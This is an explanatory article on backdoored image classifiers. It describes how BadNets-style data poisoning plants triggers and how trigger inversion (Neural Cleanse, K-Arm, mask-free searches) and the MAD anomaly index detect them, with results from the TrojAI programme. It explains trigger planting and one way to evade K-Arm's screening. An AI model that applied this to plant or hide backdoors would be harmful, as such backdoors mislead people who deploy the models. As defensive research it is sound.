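# Recovering backdoor triggers from a trained classifier, and how the method relates to mask explanations

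## Backdoored classifiers, triggers and explanation masks

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. The model assigns images that carry a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign, to a class the attacker chose, and it classifies all other images normally. Trigger inversion is a method for finding backdoors in a trained model. For each class, it uses optimization to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to that class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the method. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) had already used a very similar search to explain single predictions. That search looks for the smallest part of one image that accounts for the model's answer, and its result is called a mask explanation.

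Trigger inversion is still one of the main tools for detecting backdoors. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoor detection that included competitive rounds. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those rounds, though it takes a lot of computation.

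### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one number per class. The numbers are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted class, or label, is the one with the highest number. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the label as $F(x) = \arg\max f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the list of numbers for image $x$.

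The probabilities a classifier assigns can change without changing its label. Suppose a traffic-sign model gives "stop" a probability of 0.93. If someone smudges the photograph and the probability falls to 0.60, the label is still "stop". Because the probabilities change gradually with the pixels, a computer can calculate the gradient, which shows which small pixel changes would raise or lower them. The search for a trigger and the search for an explanation mask both depend on this gradient.

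Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The usual check afterwards is accuracy, which is the share of new, correctly labelled test images that the model gets right.

### Planting a backdoor by poisoning the training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker can add a second behaviour to a classifier by tampering with its training images, a technique known as data poisoning. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

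Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on a standard dataset of German traffic signs, with 43 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They picked a random class as the attacker's target. Their trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, where it would not cover the sign. They added the square to a portion of the training images, changed the labels of those images to the target class, and trained the model as usual. Across four tasks of this kind, they varied the poisoned share between 10 and 20 percent, aiming for a backdoor that worked reliably without greatly reducing accuracy.

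This works without changing the training procedure. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the model minimizes the usual error, summed over the clean and poisoned images. The poisoned images show many different signs but all contain the white square, so the model can easily reduce its error on them by responding to the square. Training on the clean images preserves the model's normal behaviour.

Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored classifier to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the customer has usually specified the architecture, so training has to fit the detector into the existing weights. In backdoored models that classify handwritten digits, the researchers found some first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to the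 trigger. In models for US traffic signs they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was in the image.

The *planted trigger* is the pattern the attacker used in training, and the *target class* is the class it makes the model predict. A planted trigger can be a patch, but Reese and colleagues also built models that react to a colour filter over the whole image. Besides poisoned data, *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as ways to insert a backdoor.

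The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) gives the definition as a probability:

$$\text{ASR} = P\big(\hat{y}(T(x)) = t \,\big|\, y \neq t\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image whose true class is $y$, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, $\hat{y}$ is the model's predicted class and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a trigger with no effect would still score 10 percent on a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes. In the traffic-sign model of Wang and colleagues, the white square had an attack success rate of 97.40 percent.

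### Why accuracy on clean images does not reveal it

The same model labelled 96.51 percent of clean test images correctly, compared with 96.83 percent for a model trained identically on unpoisoned data. On a test set of about 12,600 images, the difference is roughly 40 signs, small enough that a buyer would attribute it to ordinary variation between training runs.

Testing reveals a classifier's mistakes only on the images in the test set, and none of these has a white square in the corner. Wang and colleagues chose the square partly because it does not occur naturally in the images, so adding more test images of the same kind would not expose the backdoor.

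In BadNets, Gu and colleagues trained traffic-sign detectors to classify a stop sign as a speed limit when it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. A baseline without the backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0 percent on clean images. With a yellow square as the sticker, the attack worked on 90.3 percent of stop signs, and clean accuracy was 89.3 percent. With a picture of a flower, the attack worked on 93.7 percent, and clean accuracy was 90.2 percent, slightly above the baseline. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

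On clean speed-limit signs (the target class), the yellow-square model's accuracy was 82.9 percent, against 88.3 percent for the baseline, a drop that isn't visible in the averages. Someone with an honestly trained copy of the same model might have noticed it. But a customer who has outsourced the training normally has no such copy, and in the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer accepts any model that reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out images.

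NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose availability attacks, a kind of poisoning meant to make the whole model useless. A backdoor is harder to catch because the attacker wants the model to pass its tests and go into use.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. To make an ordinary adversarial example, an attacker computes a change to one image without tampering with the trained model. According to Wang and colleagues, that change works only on that image, whereas the same backdoor trigger sends arbitrary images from many classes to the target class.

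So a trigger is one change that works on almost any input, and an ordinary adversarial example is a change computed for one input. (Some attackers narrow the reach on purpose. Many of the triggers that Reese and colleagues planted worked only on images of one particular class.)

However, a pattern that changes a classifier's output on most images does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed single faint patterns that fool ordinary, unpoisoned networks on most images. They allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10, on images whose largest values are around 250. Across six well-known networks, adding one fixed pattern changed the predicted label of between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of images that were not used to compute it. This effect is weaker than a backdoor's, since any change of label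 counted as a success and the pattern covers the entire image. Still, the networks tended to assign the altered images to a few dominant classes, although the procedure was not designed to produce that result.

A *natural trigger* is a small universal change that flips a model's predictions even though nobody planted it. Natural triggers caused problems in the IARPA programme. Reese and colleagues write that trojans (their word for backdoors) and adversarial examples behave very similarly, and that a strong misclassification caused by a patch could be either. The programme's test team tried to make the two easier to tell apart by training its models to be accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major issue. NIST reports a related theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally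 occurring feature of the data.

The firm difference between a planted and a natural trigger is therefore that someone put the planted one into the model during training. Anyone who receives only the finished model has to infer from its behaviour whether this happened.

### The inspector and the explainer

Two people might now sit down with the same traffic-sign model. One is an inspector, who has received it from a supplier and must decide whether to trust it. The inspector's question is: *is there a small change that sends everything to one class?* The other has a photograph that the model has labelled, perhaps wrongly, and wants to know why. The explainer's question is: *which part of this image produced this answer?*

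Wang and colleagues assume that the inspector has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run experiments. The inspector has no images containing the trigger and does not know whether a trigger exists, what it looks like or which class it targets. The inspector therefore cannot measure the planted trigger's attack success rate, which requires triggered images. In the account of Guo and colleagues, the attacker has those images. The inspector can measure success rates only for candidate triggers found by a search.

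The explainer needs only the model and the image in question. Fong and Vedaldi call the classifier a black box, but their method computes gradients through it, so the explainer, like the inspector, needs more than the final label. Unlike the inspector, the explainer has a specific prediction to account for. If the model labels a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit, the explainer's image already contains the trigger, whether or not the explainer suspects it.

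### Masks, fills and how to measure them

Both searches describe a change to an image in two parts. The *mask* is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which says how strongly to replace that pixel. The *fill* is what goes in its place. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it completely, and values in between mix the two:

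$$\text{new pixel} = (1 - m)\cdot\text{old pixel} + m\cdot\text{fill}$$

On a colour image, the same mask value applies to all colour channels of a pixel. Fong and Vedaldi use the opposite convention, in which 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Subtracting each mask value from 1 converts between the two conventions.

Take a greyscale image of 3 by 3 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, a mask concentrated in the bottom right corner, and a plain white fill:

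$$\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.5&0.6\\0.3&0.5&0.8\end{pmatrix}\quad \text{mask}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0.5\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad \text{result}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.5&0.8\\0.3&0.75&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The corner pixel turns white, its two neighbours move halfway to white, and the other six pixels stay as they were. With a black fill, the same mask would change those three pixels to 0, 0.3 and 0.25. Fong and Vedaldi consider three fixed fills: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred version of the image. They want a fill that removes information in a fairly natural way. Wang and colleagues instead learn the fill together with the mask, because the colours of an unknown trigger are part of what the inspector wants to find.

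*Mask size* is the sum of the mask's values, also called its L1 norm. Here it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. It measures how much of the image is replaced, counting a half-replaced pixel as half. The white square on the traffic signs can be written as a mask with sixteen ones and a white fill, so its mask size is 16.

Size does not say whether the masked pixels sit together or lie scattered about. *Total variation* does. It adds up the differences between each mask value and its horizontal and vertical neighbours, so a search that penalizes it will favour smooth, connected masks. Fong and Vedaldi added this penalty because a mask that can take any shape tends to find finely structured patterns that upset the network without removing anything a person would recognize as evidence. In the settings they normally used, they raised each difference to the third power before adding. Three masks of the same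 size show the effect:

| Mask on the 3 by 3 image | Mask size | Total variation, plain differences | Total variation, cubed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graded corner above | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Two full pixels side by side, ending in the bottom right corner | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two full pixels that share no edge, in the centre and the bottom right corner | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Penalizing plain differences separates the scattered mask from the two connected ones, but gives a gradual edge and a sharp edge the same penalty. Cubing the differences makes the penalty much smaller for the gradual edge. This usually helps with mask explanations, because a soft-edged region is harder to tune to quirks of the network. But a planted trigger is often a hard-edged square, so favoring soft edges could lead a search away from the shape the attacker used.

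## Searching for the smallest trigger for each class

The inspector can use a mask, a fill and a measure of size to express the search for a hidden trigger as an optimization problem. Neural Cleanse solves this problem once for each class and flags a class as suspicious if its solution is unusually small.

### A backdoor as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Suppose three classes A, B and C lie along a line in that order. An image from C then has to cross the whole of B before the model labels it A. A planted trigger with target class A adds a second direction, in which a short step from anywhere in B or C leads into A.

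Let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest single change that moves images from all other classes into class $t$. If an attacker has planted a trigger $T$ for that class, then $T$ is itself such a change, so the smallest one cannot be larger:

$$\delta_t \leq |T|$$

Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, which makes $\delta_t$ small. A class without a backdoor has no such shortcut, so the change must replace enough of each image to outweigh the original content. Wang and colleagues therefore expect $\delta_t$ to be far below the value for every other class. This is an assumption about typical models and doesn't follow from the inequality, since a natural trigger can also be small.

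Strictly, the inequality also requires the planted trigger to reach the search's 99 percent success threshold. The white square on the traffic signs fell slightly short of that on test images, but the search still found a trigger with a mask size of 14.71, below the square's 16.

### The objective

Let $x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$ be the image $x$ after stamping, where $m$ is the mask and $\Delta$ is the learned fill, or pattern. For a candidate class $t$, the search solves

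$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $|m|$ is the mask size, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to class $t$. All images share one mask and one pattern, so the recovered trigger has to work on all of them.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much success the search trades for a smaller mask. Suppose one candidate trigger has a mask size of 16 and gives the target a probability of 0.97 on every image, for a cross-entropy of 0.030. Another has a mask size of 12 and a probability of 0.90, for a cross-entropy of 0.105. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the totals are 0.19 and 0.23, so the larger trigger has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.03$, they are 0.51 and 0.47, so the smaller one does.

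No single value of $\lambda$ suits every model. The mask size can reach 1,024 on a 32 by 32 pixel image and 50,176 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the same $\lambda$ can produce a much larger penalty on the larger image. Wang and colleagues therefore set a target success rate and adjust $\lambda$ during the run to maintain it. They report that detection is not sensitive to the exact target.

The other choices are mostly there to give the optimizer a usable gradient. A count of flipped images doesn't provide one, so the search uses the cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities. A planted patch usually has mask values of exactly 0 or 1, but restricting the search to those values would leave $2^{1024}$ possible masks for a small traffic sign image. Allowing values in between lets the optimizer adjust the mask gradually at each pixel.

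Sharing the mask across colour channels matches the way a sticker covers a pixel, and it reduces the mask on a traffic sign from 3,072 variables to 1,024. The L1 norm of the mask replaces the number of changed pixels, which has no useful gradient. The two are equal when every mask value is 0 or 1, but they can differ widely when the mask is soft. For example, 400 pixels with a mask value of 0.04 have the same L1 norm as the white square's sixteen pixels with a value of 1.

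### The search loop in the authors' code

Wang and colleagues describe the run only briefly in their paper, but the published code, Wang's *visualizer.py* (2018), contains the whole loop. It keeps values in range by optimizing unbounded variables $a$ and $b$ and converting them:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh a + 1), \qquad \Delta = 255\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b + 1)$$

The user supplies a starting mask and pattern. Starting values in the middle of the range are safer than exactly 0 or 1, where the tanh curve is flat and the gradient almost vanishes. The loop then runs as follows for each candidate class.

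1. Set $\lambda$ to 0 and clear the optimizer's memory of the previous class.
2. In each step, stamp several batches of 32 clean images, treat the candidate class as the correct answer for all of them, and update $a$ and $b$ after each batch. Average the success rate over the step.
3. If the average is at least 99 percent and the mask is smaller than any earlier one that passed, save the mask and pattern.
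4. After ten successive steps at 99 percent or more, switch $\lambda$ from 0 to a starting value that the user has chosen.
5. From then on, multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5 after ten successive steps at or above 99 percent, and divide it by about 1.84 after ten successive steps below.
6. Stop when $\lambda$ has gone both up and down at least once and the best mask has shrunk by no more than 1 percent per step for twenty steps in a row. Otherwise stop at the step limit.

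The search thus first finds any trigger that works, however large, and then shrinks it under growing pressure. The factor 1.84 is $1.5^{1.5}$. A comment in the file gives the square root of 1.5 instead, about 1.22, but the program computes the larger number, so $\lambda$ falls faster than it rises. (The default of 1.5 also has a stray comma after it, which Python reads as a tuple, so the user has to pass the number explicitly.)

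The optimizer is Adam, a form of gradient descent that uses running averages of each variable's gradient to set a separate step size for each variable. This helps when a few corner pixels have large gradients and the rest have tiny ones. The code sets Adam's two decay parameters to 0.5 and 0.9 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999, so old gradients lose their influence on the averages sooner. This plausibly suits an objective that changes whenever $\lambda$ does.

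### How many clean images the search needs

Wang and colleagues ran the search on the full training set, which has 35,288 images for the traffic signs. Few inspectors have that many, so the researchers repeated the experiment with half of the test images, about 6,300 signs. The method again distinguished all six of their backdoored models from the clean ones.

Later researchers used far fewer images. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20 per class. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, used 50 images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and required triggers to work on 90 percent of them. On other images, the triggers from Neural Cleanse worked only 42 percent of the time on average, because they were partly fitted to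 the 50 images. However, these were searches for natural triggers in an unpoisoned model, which is harder than finding a shortcut that an attacker trained into a model.

Small samples also weaken the recovery of planted triggers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) introduces an inversion method for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Cutting the image set to 500 lowered the recovered triggers' success rate by 5 to 10 percent, and cutting it to 100 lowered it by 50 to 60 percent. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 images.

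The number of clean images needed depends on the method. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) describes a way to recover a trigger from one image. It first builds a smoothed version of the classifier that resists small perturbations, then changes the image towards the target class without using a mask variable. With any method, an inspector can check whether the recovered pattern overfits the sample by holding back some clean images and measuring how often the pattern moves them to the target class.

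### Cost and early stopping

The running time of the basic search grows in proportion to the number of classes. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours in all. For larger face models with 2,622 classes, they estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class.

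Stopping each search early cut the running time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The first few steps of a search find a rough solution, and most of the remaining steps only refine it. Picking out suspicious classes depends on how the classes rank by mask size, and that ranking can settle long before the sizes do. In the face model, the target class's rank stabilized after about 12 iterations. From the tenth iteration on, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks stayed the same from one iteration to the next.

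The shortened scan therefore runs all classes together and tracks this list of 100. It stops once more than 50 classes have stayed on the list from one iteration to the next for ten iterations in a row. This stage took 35 minutes. Wang and colleagues then completed the search for the 100 leading classes and another 100 picked at random, which took 44 minutes. The random classes show how large an ordinary mask is, which is needed for the later outlier test. The shortened scan identified the target class with an anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan.

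This evidence comes mainly from one model, and the shortcut did much worse on the models from the IARPA programme. Shen and colleagues found that selecting classes once, after a few steps, gave an average detection accuracy of 58 percent over the first four rounds, where guessing gives about 50. In one model with 14 classes, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so keeping only the top five classes discarded it. In a sample of 100 backdoored models from each round, the target class had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70 percent after a short warm-up, and in about 90 percent after continued searching. Keeping 100 of 1,283 candidates worked on small face images, but an inspector can't assume that the ranking settles as quickly elsewhere.

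The number of searches grows much faster with the number of classes if the trigger works only on images from one source class, because the inspector must then search every ordered pair of classes. For the 1,283-class face model, this means 1.6 million searches, or about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Skipping the pairs makes detection less reliable. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of attack. It classified 88 percent of the models correctly when the patch worked on images from all classes, and 53 percent when it worked on images from only one.

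### Choosing classes as the search goes on

K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, selects repeatedly instead of once, early on. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each class or pair of classes is a machine, and each play is a short run of optimization aimed at finding a smaller trigger with more than 99 percent success.

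Every class first gets two rounds. After that, K-Arm picks a random class 30 percent of the time and otherwise the class $l$ with the highest score:

$$A(l) = \frac{|m_1(l)| - |m(l)|}{\text{time spent on } l} + \frac{10^5}{|m(l)|}$$

The first term is how fast the mask has shrunk since the first working trigger $m_1$, and the second is larger when the mask is already small. (Shen and colleagues print the two sizes in the first term in the opposite order, which would lower the score of a class whose mask shrinks fast and contradicts their explanation.) Speed matters more early on, when all masks are large. A clean class may start well but soon stops improving, so its score drops and the search moves to a target class that started badly.

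Even two rounds per class take a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes, so K-Arm can screen the classes first. Because poisoned training images show ordinary objects under the target's label, the model tends to give the target class a raised score on clean images too, even though that class is rarely the top prediction. K-Arm keeps a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter on at least 65 percent of the clean images. The screening needs no optimization, and on ImageNet models it reduced 1,000 candidates to about 20.

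On ImageNet models with backdoors that work on all classes, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model. K-Arm took about five hours, and K-Arm with screening took under four minutes. It also classified all 14 test models correctly, compared with 71 percent for Neural Cleanse.

An attacker who knows about the screening can train the model to keep the target's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten models with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The detection rate fell from 100 to 70 percent, but the models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80.0 to 71.4 percent. A customer would probably notice that drop when testing the model before accepting it.

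In the second to fourth IARPA rounds, K-Arm with screening was right on 78 percent of models and took an average of 138 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000. Shen and colleagues argue that searching every class to the end can also reduce accuracy, because a long enough search finds small natural triggers for clean classes. For pairs of classes, they added a check in the reverse direction, because two similar classes are easy to flip both ways but a planted trigger usually makes only one direction easy. The check doubled the time to 278 seconds and raised accuracy to 89 percent.

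### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues changed the optimizer itself. They trace many of the search's problems to the product $m\cdot\Delta$ in the stamping formula. The gradients for a single greyscale pixel show why. If $g$ is the rate at which the cross-entropy changes with the stamped pixel, the chain rule gives

$$\text{for the pattern: } m\cdot g \qquad\qquad \text{for the mask: } (\Delta - x)\cdot g + \lambda$$

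When the pattern has the wrong colour at a pixel, the mask's gradient pushes the mask value there down. As the mask value approaches 0, so does the pattern's gradient, leaving the colour little chance to improve. A pixel that would have helped in the right colour can therefore drop out of the trigger early. Adam's separate step sizes reduce the effect, but Tao and colleagues still found many local optima, solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

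Their method has no mask. Each pixel value gets one variable for brightening and one for darkening:

$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + 255\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b^{+} + 1) - 255\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b^{-} + 1)\Big)$$

The clip keeps the result within the valid range, and a penalty on the tanh terms keeps the trigger small. Both curves are flat over a long stretch at zero change, so a pixel can remain unchanged. A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero change, so few pixels would remain unchanged.

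In a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a natural trigger that changed 725 of 1,024 pixels and flipped 66 percent of airplanes to dogs. The mask-free search flipped 83 percent by changing 39 pixels, but it helped only modestly in detecting planted patches. When Tao and colleagues put their optimizer into K-Arm and tested 300 IARPA models, detection accuracy rose by 2 percentage points from just under 90 percent. An inspector needs the target class to stand out from the others, and the older search already achieves that for most patches.

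### What a scan costs now

Every optimization step runs images through the entire network and passes a gradient back, so the amount of computation depends on the classifier as much as on the method. *DeBackdoor* (2025) avoids the backward pass by using simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a trigger, keeps those that improve it, and occasionally accepts one that makes it worse to escape a local optimum. The table compares its times with those for gradient-based searches. Pixel-Backdoor is the mask-free method of Tao and colleagues.

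| Timed by | Classifier | Search | Time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Faces, 1,283 classes | Neural Cleanse | 14.6 seconds |
| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Neural Cleanse | 3.7 minutes |
| Tao and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet, single pairs of classes | Neural Cleanse | 9 minutes |
| | | Pixel-Backdoor | 4 minutes |
| *DeBackdoor*, 2025 | Traffic signs, 43 classes | Simulated annealing | 1 minute |
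| *CLIP-Inspector*, 2026 | CLIP, 50 classes | Neural Cleanse | 7 minutes |
| | | Pixel-Backdoor | 10 minutes |
| | | CLIP-Inspector | about 1 minute |

The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware, classifiers and stopping rules differ. Of the two older methods, Pixel-Backdoor was faster in its designers' own test but slower on CLIP. Even so, larger classifiers have offset the gain from better hardware. The 2026 scan with Neural Cleanse took six hours for 50 classes on an A100, while a scan of 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on a Titan X, a far less powerful card.

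Small models remain quick to scan. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse takes 2.3 seconds per sample on handwritten digits, 75 on traffic signs and 250 on a face dataset.

### How a search fails, and how to notice

Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion often needs careful tuning to converge to a meaningful pattern. An inspector can't tell from the mask size alone whether this has happened, so they should also keep the log of success rates and $\lambda$ values.

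If $\lambda$ is too high, the mask shrinks faster than the optimizer can improve the pattern, and the success rate stays below 99 percent. The normal schedule guards against this by starting $\lambda$ at 0, but the code has an early-detection setting that skips that phase. If no mask reaches the threshold, the program still returns the last one. Someone who looked only at mask sizes could then mistake a small, ineffective mask for a very small trigger and raise a false alarm.

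If $\lambda$ is too low, success stays close to 100 percent and the mask remains large. Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold takes twelve increases, or at least 120 steps, so a run with a lower step limit ends before $\lambda$ is large enough to shrink the mask. The log of such a run shows $\lambda$ only increasing. This can hide a backdoor, because the target class's mask looks as large as those of the other classes.

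An inspector cannot detect a local optimum from a single log, because success is high and the mask has stopped shrinking. Repeating the search from other starting points can reveal one, if the resulting masks differ in size or location. On two backdoored IARPA models, Neural Cleanse found triggers of 381 and 616 pixels, while the mask-free search found triggers of 86 and 351 pixels. Local optima may also account for some of the roughly 10 percent of backdoored models in which K-Arm never ranked the target class first.

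A diffuse mask has a modest total size spread thinly over much of the image. A histogram will show most of its values between 0 and 0.1. To find out whether the faint values matter, the inspector can set the smallest ones to 0 and measure success again. When Tao and colleagues trimmed Neural Cleanse triggers this way to match the pixel counts of their own triggers, average success on CIFAR-10 fell from 66 to 40 percent, so the faint pixels had contributed to that success. Such triggers are also fragile, and on ImageNet most of them stopped working after a rotation of 2 degrees.

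## Deciding from trigger sizes whether a model is backdoored

The search returns a trigger for every class, even in clean models, because a large enough patch of suitable pixels will make a model assign almost any image to almost any class. Finding a working trigger is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and the trigger's size has to be used instead. No single size limit suits all models. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the recovered mask for the target class measured 12 in a model for handwritten digits and 574 in a model for faces, which takes larger images and had a larger planted trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore compares each class only with the other classes of the same model.

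### The anomaly index

The comparison needs a measure of how much the mask sizes normally vary. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, take each size's distance from the median size, then take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class $t$, with mask size $s_t$, is

$$\text{index}(t) = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index measures how many standard deviations a mask's size is from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because a class that is hard to reach does not suggest a backdoor. If any class is flagged, they call the model backdoored and treat that class as the suspected target.

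Suppose a model with ten classes gives mask sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69. The distances from it are 57, 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, and their median is 6.5. The class at 12 has an index of

$$\frac{57}{1.4826 \times 6.5} = 5.9$$

which is far above the cutoff. The class at 60 has an index of only 0.9. In this model, any mask smaller than about 50 would look suspicious.

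The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier distorts both. The class with a mask size of 12 lies 2.68 standard deviations below the mean. If its mask shrank to 1, that distance would grow only to 2.73, because the standard deviation would also increase, while the anomaly index would rise from 5.9 to 7.1.

Wang and colleagues write that an index above 2 means a more than 95 percent probability that the class is an outlier, and that an index above 3 means a more than 99.7 percent probability that the model is infected. These percentages are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of the centre, so they reflect how rarely an ordinary class strays that far, not how likely a flagged class is to have a backdoor. Under a normal distribution, each clean class has a 2.3 percent chance of having a trigger small enough to be flagged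 at the cutoff of 2. With ten independent classes, about one clean model in five would have at least one flagged class.

### Where the index misleads

The index divides by the spread, so it can be high for a class whose trigger is still large. Take sizes of 50, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. The median is 69.5 and the MAD is 2.5, which gives the class at 50 an index of 5.3. That is nearly as high as in the first example, but this trigger is 72 percent of the median size, and the earlier one was 17 percent. The other nine classes simply happen to be very alike. An inspector who reports the ratio to the median next to the index will notice the difference. (TABOR, a later detector, judges a recovered trigger by a quality measure that includes more than its size.)

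A wide spread can instead keep a backdoored class from being flagged. Mask size cannot fall below 0, so the index of a class with a small mask can never exceed the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, no class can reach the cutoff of 2, however small its mask.

The index cannot reveal a backdoor in a model with only two classes, such as one that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both classes are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes, whether the sizes are 5 and 500 or 499 and 500.

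A class can exceed the cutoff in a model with only three classes, but whether it does depends heavily on the trigger sizes of the two clean classes. If the sizes are 12, 70 and 72, the class at 12 has an index of 19.6. If they are 12, 60 and 80, its index is 1.6, which is below the cutoff. To exceed the cutoff, the gap between the smallest and middle sizes must be at least about three times the gap between the middle and largest.

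A different problem in models with many classes is that false flags add up. At a 2.3 percent chance per class, a model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 on average. Wang and colleagues found 23 in their backdoored face-recognition model of that size, alongside the true target. If trigger sizes are normally distributed, keeping the chance of any false flag across 1,283 classes at 5 percent requires a cutoff of about 3.95, which would have missed the true target, whose index was 3.91.

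But chance may not explain those 23 flags. In the clean version of the same face model, even the class with the smallest mask had an index below 2, so there were no false flags, although 29 would be expected under a normal distribution. Mask sizes cannot be negative and their distribution tends to be lopsided, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide to how many flags to expect.

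### The first results

The 2019 tests of Neural Cleanse covered six backdoored models. Wang and colleagues poisoned four of them: the digit and traffic-sign models and two face models, one for 65 people and one for 1,283. The other two came from the inventors of Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite particular neurons in the network. Both recognized 2,622 people, and their triggers covered 7 percent of the image.

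All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In each backdoored model, the target class had the smallest mask. Four of the six produced no false flags, while the face model produced 23 and one of the Trojan Attack models produced 1.

These results established the method, but they are limited evidence for choosing a cutoff. The two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, so the comparison includes only five clean models. Every planted trigger was also meant to work on images from all classes, and the method does much worse on triggers meant to work on images from only one class.

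### The TrojAI rounds

The IARPA programme, called TrojAI, provided a much larger test. According to Reese and colleagues, its test team built 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. In each round, the team published some models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and withheld others. Competing teams submitted detection programs, which ran on government machines without internet access and estimated the probability that each withheld model was backdoored.

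The early image rounds used synthetic pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Triggers were coloured polygons or colour filters, and a model could have up to four of them. The test team also trained many models to ignore decoys, such as a trigger on the wrong class of sign, in the wrong place or in the wrong colour. A search for one patch that works on every image would miss many of these triggers.

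The programme at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes severely, and later by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reese and colleagues report these AUROC values for trigger inversion in the image classification rounds, with a dash where they list no result:

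| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
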